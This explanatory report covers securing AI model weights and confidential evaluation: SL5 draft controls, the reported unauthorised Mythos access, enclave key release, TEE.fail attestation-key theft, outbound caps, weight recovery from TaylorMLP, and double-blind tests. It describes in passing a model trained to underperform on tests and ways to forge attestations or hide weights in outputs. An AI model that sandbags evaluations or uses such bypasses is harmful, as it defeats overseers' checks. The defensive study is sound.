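When an operation on weights requires two-party authorisation, which the draft calls dual authorisation, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft applies a similar rule to rooms where staff can reach protected systems. Only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A visiting evaluator or repair technician would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, which could make long visits expensive.

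The draft acknowledges that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and leaves open whether governments would have to help. These are also plans for the future, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice at frontier developers as falling short of SL5.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

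In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and wanted the companies to fix their systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had seen.

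*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives more details from Bloomberg's account. One member of the group either worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor himself. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from another company. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

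Anthropic has confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's computing environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. The group could run the model, but there is no sign in these accounts that it obtained the weights or could read or change the model.

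If Bloomberg's account is right, the most relevant control is refusal by default. The service should check each person's permission however they found the model, so that guessing its location isn't enough to get access. Least privilege is also relevant, because a contractor who needs one model for a job shouldn't automatically have access to another. Individual logins would have made it easier to notice several people sharing one contractor's access. Threshold signing and separate approvals for new releases would have made no difference, because nobody altered the master copy.

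David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 2,000 people had only a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 86%. With 200 people, it would be about 18%.

Lindner also said that China must already have access if a random online forum did, but he offered no evidence for this guess. A June report raised a different suspicion about China. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that unnamed sources told Semafor the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using a jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable 5. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

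### Approvals in an emergency

Every extra approval takes time, which matters when a filter has a known hole. Suppose changing the filter requires signatures from three of five people, and at night each has a 60% chance of answering within an hour. The chance that at least three answer is about 68%, compared with 91% for at least two. Having signers in different time zones or a paid on-call rota would help more than lowering the threshold, and wouldn't make forgery easier. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring dual authorisation where safety depends on an immediate response.

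A developer could require fewer approvals for changes that restrict access than for changes that extend it. One person on call might be allowed to add a line to the block list or suspend a partner's account at once, while removing the line or restoring the account would need the full approval procedure. A careless or malicious employee could still block harmless requests, so the emergency change might lapse after 24 hours unless a second person confirms it. Someone then has to make sure that a necessary change doesn't lapse by accident.

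Fast restrictions can also do harm. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. More precise controls might have let Anthropic keep serving at least some of those people, if it could have established their nationality in time.

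Delays to evaluations usually come before the work starts. If an evaluator has less than a week to test a model, five days of background checks would use up most of that time. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Developers can avoid much of the conflict between security and evaluation by vetting evaluators' staff and agreeing contracts before there is a model to test. Once the model is ready, the developer only has to add its release number and an end date to an existing rule.

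## Can a developer control weights that run on a partner's machines?

Ordinary encryption stops protecting weights when a computer uses them. In the earlier example, the weights 3142 travel to the partner as 9708, but the partner's computer has to use the key 6 to turn them back into 3142 before it can run the model. An administrator who can read the computer's memory can then copy the decrypted weights.

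Homomorphic encryption lets computers calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for large models. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a model with about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for one pass, and a language model normally needs a pass for every token it writes. At three minutes per pass, a 100-token answer would take five hours, and the largest models have more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

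A developer that wants to let a partner run a model but not copy it needs the partner's machine to hide the decrypted weights from its operators.

### Releasing the key to a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's administrators should be unable to read it. Intel and AMD build versions of this feature into their server processors, and Nvidia builds one into its recent GPUs. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running. The developer can require this report before it releases the key:

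1. The developer sends the encrypted file, 9708, to the partner. It can use any route, even a public download site.
2. The partner starts an enclave and loads the developer's approved program for running the model. The hardware hashes the program and gets, say, 52.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The private key, 3, stays inside the enclave, and the public key is the pair 11 and 34.
4. The developer's key server sends the enclave a random number, 71. The report has to include this number, so the partner can't reuse an old report.
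5. The hardware signs a report that contains the program's hash, the random number and the enclave's public key.
6. The key server checks the signature, looks for 52 on its list of approved programs, checks the 71, and confirms that the partner still has permission to run the model.
7. If everything is in order, the server encrypts the key for this enclave. It raises 6 to the power 11, divides by 34 and sends the remainder, 22. The enclave raises 22 to the power 3, divides by 34 and gets 6, which it uses to decrypt the weights.

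If the partner changes the program so that it also saves the decrypted weights to disk, the program's hash changes and the server does not release the key, so the altered program cannot decrypt the weights. If the hardware works as intended, a partner with the complete encrypted file can only run the model.

An attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program lets staff save the model's internal state for debugging, they may be able to extract the weights without changing the code. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which someone runs approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that leaks data. One possible defence is hardware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence. Another is to merge operations into larger blocks and check each block for leaks in advance, though this could make the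 software harder to write.

### Refusing the key next time

To withdraw the model, the developer removes the partner's permission from the key server. An enclave that is already running has the key, so it can keep using the model until it needs the key again, which may not happen for months if the server isn't restarted. The developer can shorten the wait by writing the approved program to erase the key and the decrypted weights after 24 hours unless the key server renews its permission. The partner can't remove this rule without changing the program's hash.

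If the program asks for renewal every hour and each renewal lasts 24 hours, the site can keep working through a 23-hour breakdown of the key server. But a partner that expects to lose access could deliberately block the connection, which looks the same as a breakdown, and keep using the model for up to a day. If each renewal lasted only an hour, the partner would gain at most an hour, but a two-hour breakdown would stop the model at every site.

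A site on an isolated network can't contact the developer's key server. The developer could install a key server at the site, but the site's administrators could extract the key unless protected hardware prevents this. Zhu and colleagues' format also allows the key to be read from a local file. This works without a network, but anyone who copies the key file and the encrypted weights can decrypt the weights at any time, and the developer can't stop them.

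A tamper-resistant device at the site could preserve some control. It could release the key to an approved enclave 30 times and then require a signed renewal from the developer. If the site starts the model once a day, the developer would have to send a renewal every month, perhaps with the regular delivery of updates. The approved program would also have to stop after a set number of answers, or the site could leave it running after a single start. Counting starts and answers is safer than using an expiry date, because staff may be able to set the machine's clock back. Withdrawing the model could still take a month, compared with an hour or a day at a connected site.

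### The CryptoTensors file format

Zhu and colleagues, at Huawei and two Chinese universities, designed CryptoTensors to package encrypted weights with instructions for obtaining the key. CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, Hugging Face's popular format for storing weights. A model's weights are made up of tables of numbers called tensors. A Safetensors file begins with a header that gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The numbers follow, and a program can read the header and load only the tensors it needs.

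CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own random key. It encrypts these keys with one master key and stores the encrypted keys in the header. For the largest model Zhu and colleagues tested, the developer has to protect and release one master key instead of 707 separate ones. The header also contains the address for requesting the master key and the developer's conditions for releasing it. The developer signs the header, so a partner can't add itself to the list of approved sites.

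When a partner loads the model, the loading software on its machine checks the header's signature and then the local conditions, such as whether the device is approved. It then sends the header and evidence about the machine, which may include an attestation, to a key server that Zhu and colleagues call a key broker. The broker checks the signature and its own conditions before it returns the master key. The local checks give little protection against the partner, who can alter the loading software, so the developer should have the broker check every important condition.

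The format also detects changes to encrypted tensors, because the signed header contains a short authentication code for each one. Tensors that a developer leaves unencrypted to save time have no such code, so a partner would still want a signed manifest that covers the whole file.

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These are their results for the largest one, including its performance in Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running models:

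| Measurement | Ordinary file | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save the model | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Time to load it in Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Time to load it in vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Speed of answers in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Encryption barely slows answers because the software decrypts each tensor only once, when it loads the model. Encryption adds only 178 kilobytes to the file. If the extra loading time grew in proportion to the model's size, a one-terabyte model would take 20 to 30 minutes longer to load, a small delay for a server that restarts once a month. Better software could probably shorten the delay, because the program spends most of its time copying data within memory. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one 300-megabyte tensor, decryption took only about 14% of the total.

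They also found that encrypting a random tenth of the tensors added only about 5% to the time taken to save the model, and they suggest developers could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. But they didn't test whether a thief could repair the model using the other nine tenths, so a developer with sensitive weights would be wise to encrypt all the tensors.

CryptoTensors mainly protects the file while it is stored or sent to the partner. After decryption, the weights are in ordinary memory, where an administrator can copy them unless the whole program runs in an enclave. Zhu and colleagues also assume the key broker is trustworthy, and they leave its integration into a complete system for future work.

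### Confidential inference at cloud hosts

Confidential inference means running a model inside an enclave, which can hide both the developer's weights and the customer's questions from the cloud host. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia began shipping its H100 GPU with a confidential mode in 2023, and Microsoft's Azure, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. In May 2025 Google announced a service that combines confidential computing with H100 GPUs. The existence of these services doesn't show that AI developers rely on them to protect their most valuable weights from the host.

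GPUs are important here because large models run on many of them at once. If only the main processor has an enclave, the weights are exposed as soon as they reach a GPU. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each AI chip to protect itself, even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The chip would have to:

- keep its own keys and prove its identity with them
- block the main processor from reading its memory
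- encrypt everything it sends to other chips
- run only signed code
- resist physical tampering, for example by erasing its data when someone opens it

Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory protection and code checking still depend on an enclave in the main processor. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so the draft advises AI companies to negotiate with them while they are still designing the chips. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

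### Physical attacks on enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues also note that the commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks, so the manufacturers don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three such attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two work only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on DDR5 and defeats the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

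TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can produce a false attestation report and run AI programs without any enclave protection. SecurityWeek explains that the attack also bypasses Nvidia's protection because the GPU relies on the main processor's enclave to establish trust. Thiergart and colleagues criticise the same dependence in Blackwell.

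A stolen attestation key defeats the procedure for releasing keys. In the earlier example, an engineer at the partner site could create a key pair on an ordinary computer, write a report that gives the program's hash as 52, and sign it with the stolen key. The report would pass the checks on the developer's server, which would then send the encrypted key, and the engineer could decrypt it outside any enclave. The server's log would show a normal request from an approved program.

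SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media writes that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Enclaves have also had flaws that attackers could exploit through software alone. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 flaw that defeated AMD's integrity protection, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but an update may not stop someone who can tap the hardware.

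TEE.fail is a modest worry when the developer owns the building, because an outside hacker would have to get past the guards and break into the operating system. A partner that owns the building already has access to the machines and controls the operating system. An enclave at a partner site therefore protects well against remote hackers and against employees who can't get near the hardware, but only weakly against a partner that decides to take the weights.

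The developer can make a physical attack riskier for the partner. It could accept attestations only from machines it has registered, so a key stolen from a computer elsewhere is useless. It could also seal the machines, inspect them without warning, and require two people to be present when anyone opens a rack. These precautions depend on people the partner employs or lets into the building, so the developer still has to trust the partner to some extent.

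### Isolated weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Besides relying on chips, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues isolates the whole network where the weights are stored and used. This isolated network, termed a weight enclave, may fill a room or a building, whereas the enclaves discussed so far are parts of a single computer.

Every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and answering questions, belongs in a weight enclave. The enclave is inside a larger protected network with no internet connection. Researchers work from this larger network and send requests to the model in the enclave.

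Only tested and signed software may run where the weights are held. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type in commands to try a new way of analysing the model. They have to write the program elsewhere and get it tested and signed first. This will slow down research, but it prevents an intruder with a researcher's password from running a program that copies the weights.

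Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network link to another enclave. The larger network can span several buildings, but each link between them needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether this would keep out the most capable states.

Anything too large for the enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. To send a one-terabyte model between enclaves, the developer would copy the encrypted weights to a drive, have a courier deliver it, and release the key after it arrives. If the courier loses the drive, whoever finds it can't read the weights. Delivery might take a day, compared with 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit link. That is acceptable for a monthly release but a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites,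 which normally requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative solution.

The draft is written for AI companies' own facilities. A national laboratory may already have suitable rooms and guards, but a small evaluator probably couldn't afford a windowless room shielded against radio signals, let alone staff with the draft's highest level of vetting.

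### Limits on outgoing data

The draft's last defence against theft over a network is an outbound cap, a hard limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't exceed it.

Copying out one terabyte (eight trillion bits) at one megabit (one million bits) per second takes about 93 days. The developer has that long to notice the theft and cut the connection, compared with about two hours at one gigabit per second.

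The draft lets each organisation choose the limit and lists the right value as an open question. A thief may not need the full terabyte, because a slightly worse, compressed version of the model can still be very useful. If compression reduces the weights to a quarter of their size, the thief needs only 23 days, so the developer should base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

A thief can also steal the model faster by taking parts of it from several sites at once. Suppose twelve partner sites have the same weights and each has a cap of one megabit per second. A thief who breaks into all twelve can take a different twelfth of the file from each and have the whole model in less than eight days. Breaking into twelve sites is much harder than breaking into one, but a developer that sets each cap separately may overlook this possibility.

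Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Whether this is true depends on how many people use the model. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens per second while the model is answering, and each token takes up four bytes:

| Users receiving answers at once | Outgoing text | Time for one terabyte to leave at that rate |
|---|---|---|
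| 50 | 0.08 Mbit/s | About 3 years |
| 500 | 0.8 Mbit/s | About 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,600 Mbit/s | About 1 hour 23 minutes |

An institute with 50 testers could therefore work under a very strict cap, but a cloud host with a million simultaneous users would need a cap high enough for all their answers, and a cap that high would let a thief take the weights within hours. The draft says an organisation in this position needs other controls.

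An organisation near the limit can send out less data by doing more of the work inside. For example, if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 200-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic to an eleventh. The organisation can also send summaries of results instead of the full text.

A thief can also hide weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by encoding a few bits in the choice of words. The cap still limits the total amount of data sent out, but the transfer may be hard to notice, so Thiergart and colleagues also recommend monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic.

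A cap on outbound data does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. At a partner site, the partner may also be able to remove the device that enforces the cap or plug in a second cable that bypasses it. Like a secure enclave, an outbound cap works best when the partner wants to protect the weights and needs help against intruders and dishonest employees.

### Anthropic's outbound limits and its cloud hosts

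Anthropic already uses a form of outbound cap. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that store its weights. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits but expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed.

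To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company said it might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft requires, and that the outbound limits were a step towards this.

These measures had a narrower aim than SL5. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that specifically target the company and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

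Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. These include file integrity checks, protection against insiders, records of who did what, and approval before anyone gets access. Anthropic doesn't specifically mention limits on outbound data, which would be difficult for a host that serves many customers.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post responding to such promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud hosts. The post's author reads the policy as a commitment to withstand corporate spies even at the companies that host the weights, and doubts that Anthropic can do this. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied with a note.

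The general argument is sound for any host that can read the weights, because the developer's precautions don't protect a copy in someone else's data centre. It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its promise. The policy covered corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, and a host's employee who steals weights for their employer could count as either. The post's conclusion is also an inference about what hosts could do, not evidence that any has taken weights. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026.

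### Weights in altered form

Some researchers have tried to avoid special hardware by changing the weights. The developer releases an altered version that gives nearly the same answers as the original but should make it impractical to recover the original weights. Unlike encrypted weights, the altered version needs no key and runs on an ordinary computer.

Guanchu Wang and colleagues published a prominent example, TaylorMLP, in 2024. It also slows the model, typically by up to eight times, so that a developer can give away the slow version and charge for the fast one.

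TaylorMLP changes a language model's MLP layers. In simplified form, such a layer adds a secret number *b* to its input *z*, applies a fixed curve called an activation function, and multiplies the result by a secret weight *W*. TaylorMLP replaces this calculation with a Taylor series, a sum of simpler terms that closely follows the curve near a chosen point. The developer publishes the numbers in front of these terms and keeps *W* and *b* secret.

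Suppose *W* is 5, *b* is 2, and the curve cubes its input, so the layer calculates 5 × (*z* + 2)³. Close to *z* = 0, this is approximately 40 + 60*z* + 30*z*². The developer publishes 40, 60 and 30. For an input of 0.1, a user who doesn't know *W* or *b* can calculate 40 + 6 + 0.3 = 46.3, which is close to the original layer's output of 46.305.

However, the published numbers all come from the same two secrets, *W* and *b*. 40 is *W* × *b*³, 60 is 3 × *W* × *b*², and 30 is 3 × *W* × *b*. Dividing 60 by 30 cancels *W* and gives *b* = 2. Dividing 40 by 2³ then gives *W* = 5.

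Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, used this idea against the real scheme. The activation functions in language models are more complicated than a cube, but a computer can solve the resulting equations numerically. They applied TaylorMLP to six models from the OPT and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the altered weights. They counted a weight as recovered if the error was below 1%. Recovering the weights of the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

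### Formal definitions of a secure release

Yang and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of a precise security claim. Wang and colleagues had measured how accurate and how slow the altered models were, but hadn't defined what an attacker must be unable to do or proved that it was hard. Yang and colleagues offer three definitions, each in the form of a game that an attacker tries to win:

- Weight recovery: the attacker receives the altered weights and wins by producing numbers nearly the same as the originals.
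- Efficient inference: the attacker receives the altered weights and an input, and wins by getting the right output with less computation than the altered version needs.
- Indistinguishability: the attacker receives two sets of original weights and one altered version, and wins by telling which set it came from.

In the first two games, the attacker's advantage is the probability of winning. In the third, guessing at random wins half the time, so the advantage is twice the distance between the probability of winning and one half. An attacker who wins 75% of the time has an advantage of 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5. A scheme is secure under one of these games if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage in it.

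An attacker who can recover the original weights with little computation also wins the other two games, because they can run the recovered weights at full speed and compare them with the two candidate sets. TaylorMLP therefore fails all three definitions. But an attacker might also find a faster way to run the altered model without learning the original weights, so Yang and colleagues consider resistance to weight recovery too weak a goal by itself.

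They recommend that designers of future schemes state their security goals precisely, prove under explicit assumptions that the scheme meets them, and invite attacks before anyone relies on it. Testing beforehand is especially important because the developer can't recall an altered model. If someone breaks the scheme a year after the release, every partner that kept its copy can recover the weights.

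Even a scheme that met all three definitions would give the developer less control than a key server does. A partner could keep running the altered model indefinitely, and could train another model on its answers to imitate it.

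## How can an institute test a model when neither side will show the other its files?

Secure enclaves and key servers can protect a developer's weights from an institute that runs them, but the institute also needs to protect its test questions. These may be hazardous, and even harmless ones lose their value if the developer can train on them. When an institute sends questions over an API, the developer can read them. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it may lose control of the model.

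Test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of this for roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them. If it has memorised the answers to 40 questions, it gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, so its score rises from 50% to 60% without any gain in ability.

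Governments therefore want tests that no model has seen. The US institute CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has run about 30 models on it. If Scale used the developers' ordinary interfaces, the developers have received the questions, and the test remains useful only if none of them trains on those questions. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

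### The steps of a double-blind evaluation

Trask and colleagues propose running the test inside a secure enclave that neither side can read. They call this a double-blind evaluation. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The institute prepares its questions and the code that asks and scores them.
2. One side starts an enclave with a GPU, for example at a cloud company, and pays for it.
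3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares this with the hash it expects.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock file for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

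Starting the enclave gives a side only one privilege, the ability to switch it off. That side can therefore ruin a test, but it can't read the other side's files.

A mock file has the same format as the real one but invented contents. For example, a mock model might answer "yes" to everything. Even that would let the institute discover that its program sends questions in the wrong format and fix it before the real weights are involved.

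The sixth step is the hardest because the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets about how the model works, but the institute doesn't want to approve hidden code that might send its questions to the developer. Even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. In Trask and colleagues' solution, the enclave checks that the blacked-out lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The institute then knows that the hidden code can't send its questions to the developer, without learning what the code calculates.

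### The trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Google announced the first double-blind tests of one of its own models in August 2026. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), earlier outside tests required either the tester to hand over its questions or the developer to hand over the model's weights.

Both trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety test that the industry group MLCommons maintains. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful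 in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues give no scores, running times or costs for either trial. They don't give the model's size either, but the AILuminate test ran on a machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU, which has 80 GB of memory. If all the weights had to fit into that memory, the model has at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or 40 billion at two bytes. They say the enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the trials.

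The AILuminate trial fell short of the full procedure in several ways. Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the enclave could not check all of it against the approved list, limits that AVERI knew about and accepted.

The evaluators also could not fully verify which software the enclave's hash came from. Suppose the enclave reports the hash 52. If an evaluator builds the software from its public source code and also gets 52, it knows exactly what is running. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, but each build also uses a private signing key, so an outsider can't reproduce it. The evaluator has to rely on Google, or whoever checked Google's build process, for the claim that 52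 is the hash of the published code.

Google also owned the model, ran the data centre, and signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's role in attestation means an evaluator has to trust it more. Their claim that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory is too strong after the TEE.fail attack on the same kinds of Intel and Nvidia protection. There is no sign that Google tried to recover the data, but an institute that suspects a developer of wanting its questions should choose a different company's data centre.

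All public information about the trials comes from organisations that took part in them. Staff from Google, AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons and the Singapore institute wrote the paper.

### Earlier pilots

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used public substitutes for the secret files. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset for AISI's questions.

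Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the other 27 minutes, approximately, agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

The pilot showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure together. It couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with real secrets, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. The 2026 trials gave better evidence of trust because both the model and the questions were confidential. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

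MLCommons has used related methods in medicine. Its MedPerf platform tests models on patient data that stays at the hospital, and a later project ran encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google enclave, according to Trask and colleagues.

None of these pilots involved a model that needs many GPUs. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would fill 20 GPUs of the size used in the AILuminate trial. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that its newer Blackwell chips, which have more memory, support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and, by the company's own measurements, keep up to 98% of their normal speed. Larger groups of GPUs may also create new leaks, because the timing of messages between them can reveal something about how the model works.

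### What the results can give away

An enclave protects the files but has to let the result out, and a detailed result can reveal part of the files. Suppose an institute asks 200 dangerous questions and both sides receive this breakdown:

| Topic | Questions | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 110 | 11 |
| Common poisons | 89 | 9 |
| One rare toxin | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 21 |

The developer now knows that the institute has a question about the rare toxin and that the model answered it. The developer could train the model to refuse anything that mentions this toxin. In its next test, the institute would then find 20 dangerous answers instead of 21, though the model would be no safer on any other subject.

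The institute should merge the toxin's row with another, so that the table lists 90 questions about poisons and 10 dangerous answers. Deleting the row doesn't help, because the developer can subtract the other rows from the total. A sensible rule might merge any topic that has fewer than 20 questions into another. The two sides can write such a rule into the scoring program and approve it with the rest of the code, so that nobody sees the detailed table before the program applies the rule.

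Results can also leak the developer's secrets. If the developer can't read parts of the scoring code because they are blacked out, a dishonest institute could make the code report a score of 40.96% to reveal that the model's internal list has 4,096 numbers. The approved list of operations wouldn't prevent this, because the score is supposed to leave the enclave. Rounding scores to whole percentages leaves only 101 possible values, so each score can carry much less hidden information. The developer could also insist on reading all the code that produces the final score.

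Reporting only a yes or no, such as whether the model gave dangerous answers to more than 10% of the questions, reveals even less. But someone allowed to repeat the test with different cutoffs can find the whole percentage in seven runs by halving the range each time. The two sides therefore also need to limit the number of runs. Another protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result to hide the effect of any single item. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists it among OpenMined's tools.

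In the AILuminate trial, the model's full answers left the enclave, not just a total score. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them themselves. An evaluator with API access would see the answers too, so this probably exposed little extra about Google's model, and people may catch dangerous answers that an automatic grader misses. But someone could hide far more stolen information in full answers than in a score.

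A developer also needs some detail to fix a model. If the developer learns only that 21 of 200 answers were dangerous, it won't know what to fix. The institute can show it a few of the questions, then replace them before the next test.

### Proving which model the institute tested

An institute that cannot inspect a model's weights also cannot tell whether they are the ones the public will use. A developer could submit a more cautious version for testing and sell another. An enclave can reduce this risk by computing the hash of the weights itself and signing it together with the test result, so the institute doesn't have to trust the developer to report the right hash. Someone still has to obtain a trustworthy hash from the machines that serve the public and compare the two.

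*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. The record would link the application, the model, the scoring instructions and the output. Bicakci points out that this would prove that the right model processed the right text, but not that the model's judgement was fair or correct. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a computer did the calculation correctly without revealing the model, but it still takes far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

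*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor all data and instructions going to and from the chip. This "guarantee processor" could sign a statement that a specific model scored below a given threshold on a dangerous-capability test, without revealing the model or its exact score. If the chips that serve the public also had guarantee processors, those processors could block any model that lacked the required safeguards. Opening the enclosure would erase the key used to sign the statements.

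This is still a proposal, and it has several unsolved technical problems. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks even by hostile states, which makers of current commercial chips don't promise, and they expect early versions to be less secure. The hardware also wouldn't stop a developer from training its model to do badly on tests, and a guarantee processor could correctly certify the resulting low score. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the hardware might verify that no such training took place, but they think this would be very difficult to do while keeping the training private.

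### Contracts, visits and third parties

Simpler arrangements may be good enough when the two sides trust each other or have a third party they both trust.

| Arrangement | What the developer relies on | What the institute relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract not to log questions | Its own security, since the weights stay at home | The developer's promise and its technical competence | The institute can't check compliance |
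| Visit to the developer | Supervision of the visitors | The developer's computers not recording the questions | Travel and staff time |
| Trusted third party | The third party protecting the weights | The third party protecting the questions | Finding an organisation both accept |
| Double-blind evaluation | The enclave and its review of the institute's code | The enclave and its review of the developer's code | Code review and legal agreements |

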